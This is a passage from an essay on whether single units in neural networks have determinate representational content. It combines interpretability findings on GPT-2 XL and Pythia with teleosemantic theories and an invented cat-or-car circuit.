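Huang and colleagues used a more demanding test, in which they replaced a unit's activation with its activation on a different input. For example, they might run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2023 is" but give a unit the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is". If that unit supplies the year for the calculation, the model should continue with 2001. The researchers tested groups of units that GPT-4 had linked to numbers, verbs, times or places, with two tasks for each concept.

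Choosing units by GPT-4's descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random, except for numbers, where the descriptions helped somewhat. Choosing the units whose activations were most closely correlated with the relevant words worked much better. In the first layer, the top fifth of units by this measure produced 80 per cent of the effect, but a fifth is still hundreds of units. Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing one unit's activation changed the answer in the expected way.

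This is consistent with the result for French, because a unit can make predictions slightly better without being able to change an answer by itself, and a unit that fails on two tasks may still matter for a third. But an engineer who chose which units of GPT-2 XL to edit from their descriptions would often have done as well by picking units at random.

### What a label can leave unclear

Researchers may give a unit the same label based on what activates it, what information its activation carries, or how the network uses it. These are different claims, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for the others.

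The information an activation carries is whatever someone could infer from it, which depends on the inputs as well as the unit. Even with no change to the unit, a high value for BERT's unit 221 might suggest a question about a song to someone who knows the sentence came from Quora, but a historical event to someone who knows it came from Wikipedia.

A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* reports that, in the smallest Pythia model, more latents mark plural nouns than change the form of the verb when researchers alter them. This problem affects probing in general. Barez and colleagues describe the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of the information in activations, but warn that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from its presence.

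Gurnee and colleagues studied a group of Pythia units for which we can compare all three claims. These units always respond to punctuation that ends a sentence, so "end of sentence" is the obvious label. To see what the units do, they multiplied each unit's outgoing weights by the weights that turn the model's final activations into a score for every possible next token. This calculation leaves out any effect that passes through later layers. The units raise the scores of most tokens that begin with a capital letter, especially words like "Finally" and "However", and lower the scores of most lower-case tokens. They also raise the scores of a few lower-case tokens, including "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the units also help the model produce web addresses.

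In a published novel, these differences hardly matter. Punctuation activates the unit, the activation is good evidence that a sentence has ended and that a capital letter comes next, and the network uses it to predict the capital. Now suppose the network processes messages from someone who never uses capitals. Full stops presumably still activate the unit, and its activation is still evidence that a sentence has ended. It is no longer evidence that a capital comes next, but the unit still pushes the network towards predicting one. Its activation after every full stop is therefore correct if the unit represents the end of a sentence, but wrong if it represents that a capital letter comes next.

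## What fixes the content of a state, and why is a single content hard to secure?

Whether the full-stop unit is wrong about messages without capitals depends on its content, and its behaviour fits more than one possible content. Since about 1980, philosophers have proposed several theories of which facts give a state its content, mostly using animals as examples. They try not to explain content by what anyone means or intends, because meanings and intentions already have content.

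### Why correlation is not enough

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever always causes it. This faces the disjunction problem, which Fodor raised in 1987. The cow mistaken for a horse is one example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a similar one, in which Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. On this proposal, her state represents "cat or small fox", which would mean she made no mistake.

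Replacing "always" with "usually" does not help. Suppose cats cause 95 of every 100 occurrences of Joan's state, and small foxes cause the other five. Then "cat" is true on 95 per cent of these occasions, but "cat or small fox" is true on all of them. Adding an alternative can never make a content less probable, so if we choose the most probable content, we will never prefer "cat" to the longer list. "Something or other" would qualify as well as the longer list, because it is also true on every occasion.

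Another option is to say that a state represents only what causes it in good conditions, such as daylight and close range. But the conditions that suit a state representing cats may not suit one representing stars. Unless something else identifies the good conditions, we need to know what the state represents before we can say which conditions are good.

Fred Dretske, who had based a theory of content on information, looked for that something else in biology. In his strict sense, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs, so a state cannot indicate something false. But a state can have the function of indicating a condition and fail to indicate it, just as a broken fuel gauge fails to show how much petrol is left. In 1986 Dretske proposed that representations are states with the function of indicating something.

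### Content from functions

The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin. A damaged gland that secretes none still has that function, which is why we call it damaged. A theory of functions therefore has to distinguish what a thing is supposed to do from what it actually does.

Philosophers usually define a thing's function by its history, as the effect that explains why selection favoured things of its type. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function. Some philosophers count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers descend from wings that were once for flying. Some also count learning as a kind of selection, which matters for neural networks because they are trained.

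Teleosemantic theories explain content by functions, usually of this historical kind. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, gives a basic version with two requirements. A state has the content *p* if its past successes set a standard by which it should occur only when *p* is true, and if it belongs to a family of states, each with a different condition.

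For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped beavers when there was danger nearby at that time, so a splash represents danger at the place and time of the splash. A splash somewhere else represents danger somewhere else, which is why the splashes form a family. Beavers also need oxygen to benefit from diving, but they need it equally for every splash, so no splash represents oxygen. This also explains how a predator alarm that is usually false can still represent a predator, because it only has to be right often enough to be useful.

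### Fly, food or black dot?

Philosophers usually test these theories on a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. When such a thing casts an image on the frog's retina, certain neurons fire, and their firing directs the tongue. The thing is usually a fly, which the frog eats. (The example simplifies real frogs, which use several visual cues and vary their response.) What does the firing represent?

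Teleosemantics rules out some candidate contents, such as pellets. A pellet from an air gun also sets off the neurons, but swallowing pellets never helped the frog's ancestors, so the firing does not represent pellets. Fodor objected that "fly or pellet" fits the frog's history just as well as "fly", because the ancestors never met a pellet. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, replied that the content must help to explain why the ancestors succeeded, and adding "or pellet" does not help to explain that. Bergman finds this convincing. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, adds that Fodor could equally have chosen "fly or flying pig". If such artificial combinations are a problem, they are a problem for philosophy in general, not just for theories of content.

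However, the frog's history does not decide between "small dark moving thing", "fly" and "frog food". All three help explain why its ancestors survived. They responded to small dark things to catch flies, and they caught flies to eat. Karen Neander, another teleosemanticist, calls the candidates at the start of this chain "low" and those at the end "high".

Suppose that a small dark thing crosses the frog's view in 100 of every 1,000 moments. Of these 100 things, 80 are flies, and 72 of the flies are edible. The neurons fire at every small dark thing and at nothing else, and the frog always catches its target.

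| Candidate content | Share of firings that are correct | Average number of meals per correct firing |
|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | 100% | 0.72 |
| Fly | 80% | 0.90 |
| Frog food | 72% | 1.00 |

With a low content, the frog is right more often, but being right is less useful than it would be with a high content. Bergman credits this observation to Manolo Martínez, who worked it out formally. The basic theory doesn't determine whether being right more often matters more than the usefulness of being right.

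The frog's state could also represent something inside the frog, such as the image on its retina. Dretske raised a similar difficulty with bacteria that live in the sea and need water without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field, which guides them down to water with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-free water, but the representation is accurate if they represent the direction of magnetic north at that spot.

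### What the state is for, or what sets it off

Millikan's own theory concentrates on the consumer, the part of the system that uses the state, which in the frog is the mechanism that moves the tongue. A representation is there to guide its consumer, so its content should be whatever has to be true for the consumer to do its job the way it did for the frog's ancestors. The tongue mechanism's job is to provide food, and it did this when there was food where the tongue was going. The firing therefore represents frog food at that place rather than the image on the retina, which doesn't provide food.

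The problem is that catching a fly benefits the frog only if the fly is not infected and no crow is waiting to eat the frog. In Neander's example of a male hoverfly chasing a female, the male's ancestors reproduced only when the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. If all these conditions are part of the content, a male that chases an infertile female misrepresents her. Millikan answers that the producer of the state (here the frog's visual system) must also be able to pick up signs of whatever the state represents, and nothing in the light from a fly reveals an infection or a crow. Martínez disagrees, holding that producers can generally detect even such specific conditions, in the sense of "detect" that Millikan needs.

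Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu, a species of imaginary animals, raises a further difficulty. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. Selection favours the mutation solely for this reason. On Millikan's theory, the state represents that there are no predators around, although a kimu might not recognise a predator if it met one.

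Neander's theory gives the kimu's state the content one would expect, "red". On her theory, a state's content is what selection shaped its producer to respond to. In the frog, that is small dark moving things. Her main argument is that a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is working as it should, so it is odd to say that it has made an error. Healthy people often make errors too, but Neander attributes these to learning and inference, whereas the frog's response is presumably innate.

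This theory has the opposite weakness. The frog's visual system responds to small dark things only by responding to light on the retina, so it is hard to say why its state represents the small dark thing rather than the retinal image. Neander tried to exclude the retinal image, but Bergman cites several critics who think she failed. Her view also makes the frog's behaviour harder to understand, because shooting out a tongue is much less obviously sensible as a response to a dark speck than as a response to food.

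### Explanations and statistics

Nicholas Shea begins with the tasks a system performs, such as getting food, and asks what explains its success. The explanation may be a correlation between an internal state and some condition in the world, or a correspondence between a set of states and a set of things, as when distances on a map match distances on the ground. For Shea, the correlation or correspondence that directly explains success fixes the content. The frog's neurons correlate with dark specks, but this helps the frog eat only because dark specks correlate with food. The direct explanation is the correlation with food, so this approach favours the higher candidates. It is less clear that the approach can separate properties of the same insect, such as being a fly and being edible. Bergman lists Shea among the philosophers who have suggested that some contents really are indeterminate.

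Artiga's proposal is meant for these properties. He accepts that Millikan's account of consumers excludes light and retinal images. This leaves several properties that tend to occur together and all help to explain the consumer's success. On his proposal, the content is the property that best explains why the others occur with it.

His example is a group of neurons that dragonflies use to intercept prey. Suppose that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, and that the remaining candidates are "mosquito", "small", "winged" and "nutritious". Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, winged and nutritious. None of the other properties explains as much. For example, being small doesn't explain why the prey has wings, and being nutritious doesn't explain why it is small. The neurons therefore represent mosquitoes. The same reasoning gives "fly" for the frog.

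But dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers. Being an aphid explains being small and nutritious just as well as being a mosquito does, and neither kind of insect explains the presence of the other. Artiga accepts that the content is then "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", or roughly "bug". This reasonably describes what a dragonfly hunts, but it means his theory does not always avoid disjunctions. The theory also needs an objective ranking of explanations. Artiga offers the number of properties explained as one standard, but the ranking then depends on which properties are counted.

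Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, proposes a statistical criterion that he thinks neuroscientists already use implicitly. Suppose that a neuron helps people to recognise faces, and that it might represent the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears or the width of the mouth. On Heemskerk's view, its content is the one with which it shares the most mutual information. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

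*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

Here *X* might be the neuron's activity and *Y* the distance between the eyes. The sum runs over every pair of values *x* and *y*. If *X* and *Y* are independent, *p*(*x*, *y*) equals *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. The total rises as *X* and *Y* become more closely related.

In the invented frog, the neurons' firing shares 0.47 bits of information with the presence of a small dark thing, 0.33 bits with the presence of a fly and 0.29 bits with the presence of food. If all three were candidates, the criterion would select the small dark thing. It would not favour "something or other", as a rule that picks the most probable content would, because "something or other" is true whether or not the neurons fire and so shares no information with their firing.

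But mutual information alone does not solve the disjunction problem. If a state occurs exactly when a cat or a small fox is in view, it shares more information with "cat or small fox" than with "cat". The retinal image is also a strong candidate for the content of the frog's state, because all the information the frog's neurons carry about the speck reaches them through that image. Heemskerk therefore compares only candidates that are relevant to the state's function, and the account depends heavily on this restriction.

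Heemskerk follows Robert Cummins in defining a part's function as its contribution to something the whole system can do, such as recognising faces. Such a function doesn't depend on selection or any other history, which would suit anyone who doubts that training resembles evolution. Many teleosemanticists object that these functions don't explain malfunction, since they depend on what the part currently does. Heemskerk argues that they can. He also accepts that several candidates may tie for the most information, in which case the state's content is naturally indeterminate.

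### Could the frog's state have several contents?

Bergman thinks the search for a single content may be a mistake. Philosophers disagree about both the right answer for the frog and how to reach it. Some favour "food" because it makes sense of the frog's behaviour, while others favour "small dark thing" because it reflects what the frog can tell apart. Both standards are real and come from the frog's history, and Bergman sees no neutral way to choose between them. He argues that the best explanation is that the state has all of these contents.

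This argument is only suggestive, since people also disagree about questions that have definite answers, but it removes one reason for insisting on a single content. The indeterminacy has limits, since nobody thinks that the frog represents pellets or distant helicopters. Bergman imagines a sentence that is indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there". A talking frog that heard this sentence would still know what to do.

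In a later paper, *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) examines whether a state with several contents can still do what we expect of a representation. Such a state can still be wrong, but only in certain respects. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the firing is correct as a representation of a small dark thing but incorrect as a representation of a fly. The state can also still carry information and help explain behaviour, because its contents do not contradict one another. A fly is a small dark moving thing, so both contents can be true at once. Each describes part of what happened when the frog's ancestors caught a meal.

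This view faces three difficulties. Because we normally think of truth as all or nothing, Bergman has to separate a state's being correct from its being true. The basic theory also counts the retinal image as one of the contents, which hardly anyone accepts. And scientists usually attribute one content to a state, which Bergman explains as convenient shorthand for a more complicated set of facts. Artiga is less willing to accept indeterminacy. He warns that many states in the human brain would then lack a determinate content too, contrary to what cognitive scientists generally assume.

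In his earlier paper, Bergman also compared the frog's state to a vague word like "bald", which is usable despite having no precise meaning, but he largely gives up this comparison in the later one. The frog's state clearly meets the conditions for each of several contents, whereas with "tall", another vague word, it is unclear whether any exact height, such as 180.0 or 180.1 centimetres, is the right cut-off.

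The more serious worry is that the indeterminacy might spread to human thought. If the frog's history doesn't settle whether its state represents flies or specks, our own history might not settle what we believe when we think there is a fly in the room. Bergman replies that human beliefs have many more connections than the frog's state. We can come to believe that there is a fly in the room because we see it, hear it buzzing or someone tells us, so the belief has no single trigger that it could represent instead. We can respond by swatting the fly, opening a window or covering the food, so the belief's content isn't tied to the success of any one action either. The presence of a fly in the room helps all of these actions succeed.

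One could still say that the belief represents a long list of triggers, "buzzing, or a moving speck, or …". Dretske answered that learning keeps changing the list. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore specks that come just after the pop of an air gun. If its state represented specks, the frog would now miss things it used to represent correctly, even though it has become better at feeding itself. It is more natural to say that the state represented flies, or edible things, all along. However, Bergman acknowledges Peter Schulte's reply that the content might have changed as the frog learned.

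Martínez raises a harder case, the belief that there was food in the Pinatubo volcano during an eruption in 1993. Nobody could have got that food, so the belief's content cannot be a condition for getting the food. Past successes with nearby food fit many rules that assign the same contents to beliefs about nearby places but different contents to the belief about the volcano. Bergman expects teleosemantics to be able to choose between these rules but leaves the defence of that claim for another occasion. He gives good reason to think that rich connections make contents more determinate, but he does not prove that human beliefs escape the problem completely.

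### Cats, cars and frogs

In the frog's normal surroundings, a small dark moving thing is usually a fly, and a fly is usually food. The candidate contents usually occur together, so the question is how to describe one kind of occasion. Unit 55 responds to cat faces and car fronts, which mostly occur apart, so we also have to ask on which kinds of occasion its response is correct.

This difference affects the replies. Bergman could give the frog's state several contents because one fly can make them all true, but a cat's face does not make "car front" true. Artiga looks for the property that best explains why the candidates occur together, but with cats and cars there is very little co-occurrence to explain. The dragonfly is an intermediate case. Mosquitoes and aphids need not occur together either, but both are small and nutritious, and they feed the dragonfly in the same way. Olah and colleagues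 looked for something that cats and cars had in common and did not find it.

We can call these the frog's problem and the cat-and-car problem. A polysemantic unit can have both. Suppose we ignored cars and agreed that unit 55 represents something to do with cats. It might represent cats, a cat-like texture or images that people have labelled "cat". For most of the photographs used in training, these would come to the same thing, like flies and food for the frog. They come apart only in unusual cases:

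| Photograph that activates the unit | If it represents a cat | If it represents a cat-like texture | If it represents an image labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary cat, labelled "cat" | correct | correct | correct |
| A hairless cat, labelled "cat" | correct | error | correct |
| A furry cushion, labelled "cushion" | error | correct | error |
| A cat asleep on a sofa, labelled "sofa" | correct | correct | error |

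"Car front" has the same three possible readings, so even the content "cat or car front" has nine versions. A theory that gave us a reason to choose "cat" over "cat-like texture" would also need to establish whether the unit's responses to cars are errors. If they are not, we would still have to choose between the three readings of "car front".

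## Can one unit that responds to several features have a single content?

Claims about what unit 55 represents are hard to check because InceptionV1 has too many connections for anyone to trace everything the unit affects. The circuit below is invented and far simpler than any real network, so we can trace everything its units affect. One of them responds to both cats and cars.

### A circuit with a shared unit

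The circuit has three units, each of which is either 0 or 1. Unit *f* is 1 when the photograph contains fur, and unit *m* is 1 when it contains metal. Unit *h* is 1 when the photograph contains a cat, and also when it contains a car. Two outputs use these units:

cat output = ReLU(*h* + *f* − 1)

car output = ReLU(*h* + *m* − 1)

The cut-off at zero is usually called ReLU. The cat output is 1 only if *h* and *f* are both 1, and the car output is 1 only if *h* and *m* are both 1.

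| Photograph | *h* | *f* | *m* | Cat output | Car output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kettle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat on a car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog beside a car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 1 |

The circuit sorts cats, cars, dogs and kettles correctly, although *h* alone does not distinguish cats from cars and *f* alone does not distinguish cats from dogs. The cat output works because, of these four things, only the cat sets both *h* and *f* to 1.

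In the last photograph, the car sets *h* to 1 and the dog sets *f* to 1, so the cat output responds although there is no cat. Similarly, two features in the pentagon together produced a positive readout for a third.

Let us grant that *f* represents fur and *m* represents metal. What does *h* represent?

### One unfamiliar content

Perhaps *h* has a single content for which we have no word. In these photographs, *h* is 1 whenever something with its own output is present, so it might represent "something the network has an output for", with fur and metal determining which thing it is.

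The blog post that compared such units with the word "gate" suggests something similar about language models. It reports that few of the units examined in GPT-2 XL combined unrelated things. More often, a unit had an abstract theme, such as the closing remarks of a sales email. Even a unit that responded to both erotic stories and cooking instructions seemed to have pleasure as its theme.

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with what they call mixed selectivity. A neuron has mixed selectivity if its activity depends on several statistically independent variables, and pure selectivity if it depends on only one. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, describe pure selectivity as the exception in much of the cortex. They also show that the classification depends on how the researcher defines the variables. Suppose a neuron's activity follows the total amount of praise,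 written and spoken. A researcher who treats written and spoken praise as two variables will find mixed selectivity, while one who measures praise in general will find pure selectivity. Tye and colleagues consider both descriptions valid.

A unit's content need not match a familiar word like "praise". Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the contents of language models may be "partly or fully alien". The models' learning history and standards of success differ from ours, so they may divide up the world differently, even though they learn from text that people wrote.

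Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of monkeys, described in Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025), provides a modest example. The researchers recorded from neurons that respond to faces. They marked landmarks on 200 photographs of faces and calculated which combinations of landmark positions varied most. The one that varied most involved the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. English has no word for this combination, but the researchers could define it exactly, generate new faces that varied along it, and measure how neurons responded.

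Unfamiliar contents are too easy to propose. The blogger who saw a theme of pleasure in the erotic stories and recipes also noticed that the word "cream" seemed to connect the two. These are very different accounts of what the unit responds to, and someone else could easily add a third. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, asks what reason we could have for believing in contents that people could not interpret even in principle.

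A fair reply is that an unfamiliar content should have to meet the same requirements as a familiar one. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a theory of content for neural networks should separate content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify the vehicles of content, and help to predict the effects of intervening on them. Researchers can at least begin to test a content defined by measurement, such as the combination of face landmarks.

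"Something on the network's list" is a poor candidate for what *h* represents. If an engineer added an output for boats, boats would be on the list, but *h* would still be 0 for a boat until someone changed its connections. If she deleted the car output, every response to a car would become an error, although *h* had not changed. An unfamiliar content adds nothing to "cat or car" until somebody finds a property that cats and cars share and that dogs and kettles lack.

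### "Cat or car"

The disjunctive content fits the circuit much better. In 1984 Geoffrey Hinton described a code in which each unit stands for a set of items, and the active units together pick out whatever belongs to all their sets. Duede quotes this description, and the invented circuit works the same way. Unit *h* stands for cats and cars, unit *f* stands for cats and dogs, and only cats are in both sets. If *h* represented only cats, it would be unclear why the cat output needed *f*.

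Brains may use disjunctions in a similar way. Tye and colleagues discuss a mouse that smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and later comes across both fruits. It should eat the fruit that matches the smell. Let *C* be 0 if the breath smelled of banana and 1 if it smelled of strawberry, and let *S* be 0 if the fruit in front of the mouse is a banana and 1 if it is a strawberry. A neuron that applies a threshold to any weighted sum of *C* and *S* cannot respond to both matches without also responding to a mismatch.

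Adding a third neuron with activity *r* = 1 − *S* × *C* solves the problem. The sum 3 − *C* − *S* − 2*r* is 1 for both matches and 0 for both mismatches, so one further neuron can tell them apart. The third neuron is active except when strawberry is both on the breath and in front. One could say it represents "banana on the breath or banana in front", a disjunction, or "at least one banana", which sounds like a single property. The two phrases have the same conditions of correctness, so the difference between a disjunctive content and a single one is here only one of wording.

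"Cat or car" is also a definite content. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, stress that a state which represents "red or left" does not represent red. If something green moves left, the state is correct, but a representation of red would be wrong. Similarly, if *h* represents "cat or car", it represents neither cats nor cars. It has one correctness condition, and either a cat or a car is enough to meet it.

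The usual objection is the disjunction problem again, because disjunctive contents count errors as correct responses. Suppose *h* is also 1 for foxes. A fox has fur, so the cat output wrongly responds. If we extend the content of *h* to "cat or car or fox", its response to foxes is no longer an error, and we could likewise add everything else that ever sets it to 1.

But we can limit the list to things for which *h*'s response helps make one of the outputs correct. Cats belong on the list because the cat output would stay at 0 without the response to them, and cars belong because the car output depends on *h* in the same way. The response to foxes only ever makes the cat output wrong, so we leave foxes off the list and *h* misrepresents them. Millikan excluded pellets from the content of the frog's state for much the same reason. However, researchers seldom know which of a real unit's responses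 help make an output correct.

The dog beside a car is a harder case. There is a car, so *h* is correct. There is fur and metal, so *f* and *m* are correct too. But the cat output is wrong, so the circuit has made a mistake even though none of its three units misrepresents anything.

This need not count against the disjunctive answer. Suppose someone knows that there is a cat or a car in the garage, and also that there is something furry in it. Both beliefs are true, but if they conclude from them that there is a cat, their reasoning is faulty. The circuit goes wrong in the same way, because none of its units indicates which object the fur belongs to.

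### A different content for each output

On Millikan's theory, the content of a state depends on its consumer, and *h* has two consumers, the cat output and the car output. The invented circuit has no past, so we will assume that its outputs have the functions their names suggest. A cat is present when *h* helps the cat output respond correctly, and a car is present when it helps the car output do so. So *h* represents a cat for the cat output and a car for the car output. This means *h* can again be wrong in the ordinary way. In the photograph of the dog beside a car, it is correct for the car output and wrong for the cat output, which is the output that fails.

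However, *h* is now wrong for the cat output whenever a car appears. If cats and cars are equally common, that is half of the time. A high error rate does not by itself rule out representation, since a predator alarm can be false most of the time and still represent a predator. But a false alarm makes an animal run away for nothing, whereas the cat output correctly stays at 0 when the circuit receives a photograph of a car. It seems odd to say that *h* misrepresents the car when the cat output needs only its usual sum to get the right answer.

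A defender can choose the content more carefully and say that, for the cat output, *h* represents "if there is fur, there is a cat". A fox makes this false, as does a dog beside a car, but a car without fur does not. On this reading, *h* is wrong for the cat output exactly when that output responds and no cat is there.

This works, but it makes the content closer to a description of the wiring than of the photograph. It now refers to fur, which *h* does not respond to, and an engineer could change the content by connecting the cat output to some other unit in place of *f*. That content would also be correct for a photograph of a bare wall, if something ever set *h* to 1 there.

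Real units also have far more than two consumers. In *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, Artiga treats this as a serious difficulty for the simple form of the theory. That form pairs one sender (the mechanism that produces the state) with one receiver (the consumer), but in the brain many neurons send signals to many others. He looks for a solution in mathematical models of how signalling evolves.

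### Does someone have to choose?

Hacohen and Vishne think that no list of consumers could settle what such a state represents. Their argument starts from an influential experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013). Two macaques watched arrays of red and green dots, some of which moved together. On each trial, a cue indicated whether the monkey had to judge the direction of movement or the main colour. The researchers recorded from more than 1,000 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, most of which had mixed selectivity. Across the whole group, however, movement and colour varied along roughly perpendicular directions, so the researchers could determine both from the same activity.

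Hacohen and Vishne use two neurons to show how a group can represent several things at once. The first neuron's activity is (*X* + *Y*)/2 and the second's is (*X* − *Y*)/2. If the first neuron's activity is 1, *X* might be 2 and *Y* might be 0, or the other way round. But adding the two activities gives *X*, and subtracting the second from the first gives *Y*. According to Hacohen and Vishne, neuroscientists now routinely treat a single state of a group of neurons as representing several things in this way.

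Hacohen and Vishne find it puzzling that one unit could have two contents, because they think a state that represents something represents only that thing. A state can then have two contents only relative to two different factors, just as a well-known drawing shows a rabbit when seen one way and a duck when seen another. Two consumers could be the two factors, but they exist side by side, so we arrive at the content "cat" only by considering the cat output and ignoring the car output. Hacohen and Vishne argue that nothing in nature makes this selection, but a researcher with a particular interest does, so the content depends partly on the researcher. They apply this conclusion only to the representations that neuroscientists posit in their explanations, not to thoughts.

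The last step is doubtful. A town can be north of one city and south of another without anyone ignoring either city. Similarly, *h* could represent a cat for one output and a car for the other whether or not anyone was interested. The researcher would choose only which of these facts to mention.

Their evidence also doesn't transfer easily to *h*. A group of neurons can misrepresent colour while representing movement correctly, because the two vary along separate directions, but a single number has no separate parts for cats and cars.

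The philosopher Frances Egan gives the researcher a larger role. As Heemskerk presents her view, a complete explanation of a mental ability needs three things: the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the structures and steps it uses to compute it, and what its states normally vary with. On this view, content is a "gloss" that scientists add to this already complete explanation to connect the calculation with what interests their readers.

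The invented circuit looks like a good example in support of Egan's view. The two equations and the facts about when *h*, *f* and *m* are 1 account for everything the circuit does. "Cat or car" seems to be a convenient summary of those facts.

Heemskerk replies with the example of neurons that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao described each face by 50 measurements, 25 of shape and 25 of appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. They found that some neurons respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Both kinds multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results. Heemskerk argues that because the function is the same, the researchers could distinguish the two kinds only by content. Egan could answer that the weights differ, which is also a mathematical difference. Heemskerk responds that no mathematical principle explains why the weights have those values.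 We understand what the neurons contribute to recognising faces only if we know which aspects of a face the weights apply to.

Egan's account already includes facts about what a state varies with, so this does not quite refute it. Heemskerk's better point is that there are too many such facts. For example, faces usually appear with hands, but hands play no part in recognising faces. He therefore restricts content to what later parts of the system can recover from the state, which can differ from what researchers can recover with their instruments. The evidence in his example is incomplete, because Chang and Tsao mainly showed that researchers can reconstruct faces from the activity of about 200 neurons. It is still a hypothesis that the monkey's brain does something similar.

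Under this restriction, *h* represents that there is a cat or a car, because neither output could recover more than that from *h* alone. Someone writing about pets might prefer to call *h* a cat unit, but that preference would not change what the outputs can recover. Heemskerk requires only that this kind of restriction make the content precise enough for the explanation at hand, not that it leave exactly one content.

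### No content in a single unit

The arguments so far depend on *h* being the sort of thing that can have a content. Duede doubts this for the units of deep networks in general. He distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, which neuroscientists and AI researchers often use, a state represents something if it has an identifiable effect that helps to achieve a goal. In the relational sense, a model represents something by corresponding to it, as a scale model of a bridge corresponds to the bridge. Duede grants that networks represent in the functional sense and that their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but he finds no good reason to think that the units in between correspond to particular aspects of the world.

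Duede's main argument concerns distributed codes. In a fully distributed code, every unit takes part in representing every content, so altering one weight, adding one training example or training the network again would change what every unit contributes. He concludes that any content a unit had would be highly contingent, and that we have no good reason to expect a unit to have any.

This does not follow from contingency alone. The word "gate" might have meant something else if English had developed differently, but it still has a definite meaning now. Real networks are also probably not fully distributed. When Gurnee and colleagues kept one unit of the smallest Pythia model at zero, predictions got worse for French text but hardly changed for other languages. In the invented circuit, *h* is already 0 for an ordinary dog, so it makes no difference to the output. Duede has a stronger case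 when he says that a correlation between a unit and some feature leaves the unit's content open.

Rosa Cao, a philosopher of neuroscience, points out in passages from 2012 that Artiga quotes that a neuron can act only on other neurons and the cells that support them. In her view, a receiver must be able to act on the outside world and affect what happens to it in order to receive a message about that world. Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, quote her as saying that if a neuron represented anything, it might be something like "I'm active! I'm active!"

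Cao compares the neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following rules for matching symbols. A neuron likewise turns inputs into outputs without access to how these relate to the world. According to Cao, the whole organism is the clearest example of a receiver that does have such access.

The circuit's cat output adds two numbers, subtracts one and applies a cut-off. It cannot affect a cat or be affected by one. But the same would be true if *h* responded only to cats. So if Cao is right, *h* lacks content because it is a single unit, not because it responds to two kinds of thing. An image classifier as a whole does not act on cats either, so her standard might leave the entire network without content, unless the people who use it count as part of the system.

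Philosophers have criticised this position from both sides. Artiga objects that standard teleosemantics requires a receiver only to be a mechanism with the right function, not an agent, and a mechanism inside an animal can have such a function. Hutto and Myin agree with Cao about single neurons but go further and deny that any activity in the brain has content. In their view, the brain is sensitive to regularities in the world and uses them to guide the organism's behaviour without representing anything.

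### Altering *h*

So far the answers have differed mainly in what they count as an error. They also lead to different expectations about what happens when someone changes *h* by hand and leaves the other units alone. The equations give the results:

| Photograph | Change to *h* | Cat output | Car output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | from 1 to 0 | from 1 to 0 | stays at 0 |
| Car | from 1 to 0 | stays at 0 | from 1 to 0 |
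| Dog | from 0 to 1 | from 0 to 1 | stays at 0 |
| Kettle | from 0 to 1 | stays at 0 | from 0 to 1 |
| Bare wall | from 0 to 1 | stays at 0 | stays at 0 |
| Cat | from 1 to 2 | from 1 to 2 | from 0 to 1 |

The label "cat" leads to the wrong expectation for the car and the kettle, so it fails. With the label "cat or car", a 0 should remove both answers, and a 1 should produce whichever answer the other units support, or neither if they support neither. The first five rows match these expectations.

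If all we know about an unfamiliar property is that cats and cars have it, saying that a unit *h* represents that property leads to the same expectations as saying that it represents "cat or car". To make a different prediction, we have to specify a property that we can look for in other things. For example, if *h* responds to thin, bright lines, such as whiskers and chrome trim, it should also be 1 for a bicycle wheel. It should drop to 0 if we remove the whiskers from a photograph of a cat without altering the unit.

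If *h* has a different content for each output, we should be able to alter those contents separately. An engineer could cut the connection from *h* to the cat output but not the one to the car output. The circuit would then miss every cat and still recognise every car. This result is compatible with the label "cat or car", but we would not have expected it from that label.

The last row also favours this answer. If the content of *h* is "cat or car", we have no reason to expect the car output to respond to a photograph of a cat merely because *h* is larger than usual. That response makes sense if, for the car output, a larger *h* counts as stronger evidence of a car. However, *h* is never 2 in normal use, so one can reasonably deny that this value has any content.

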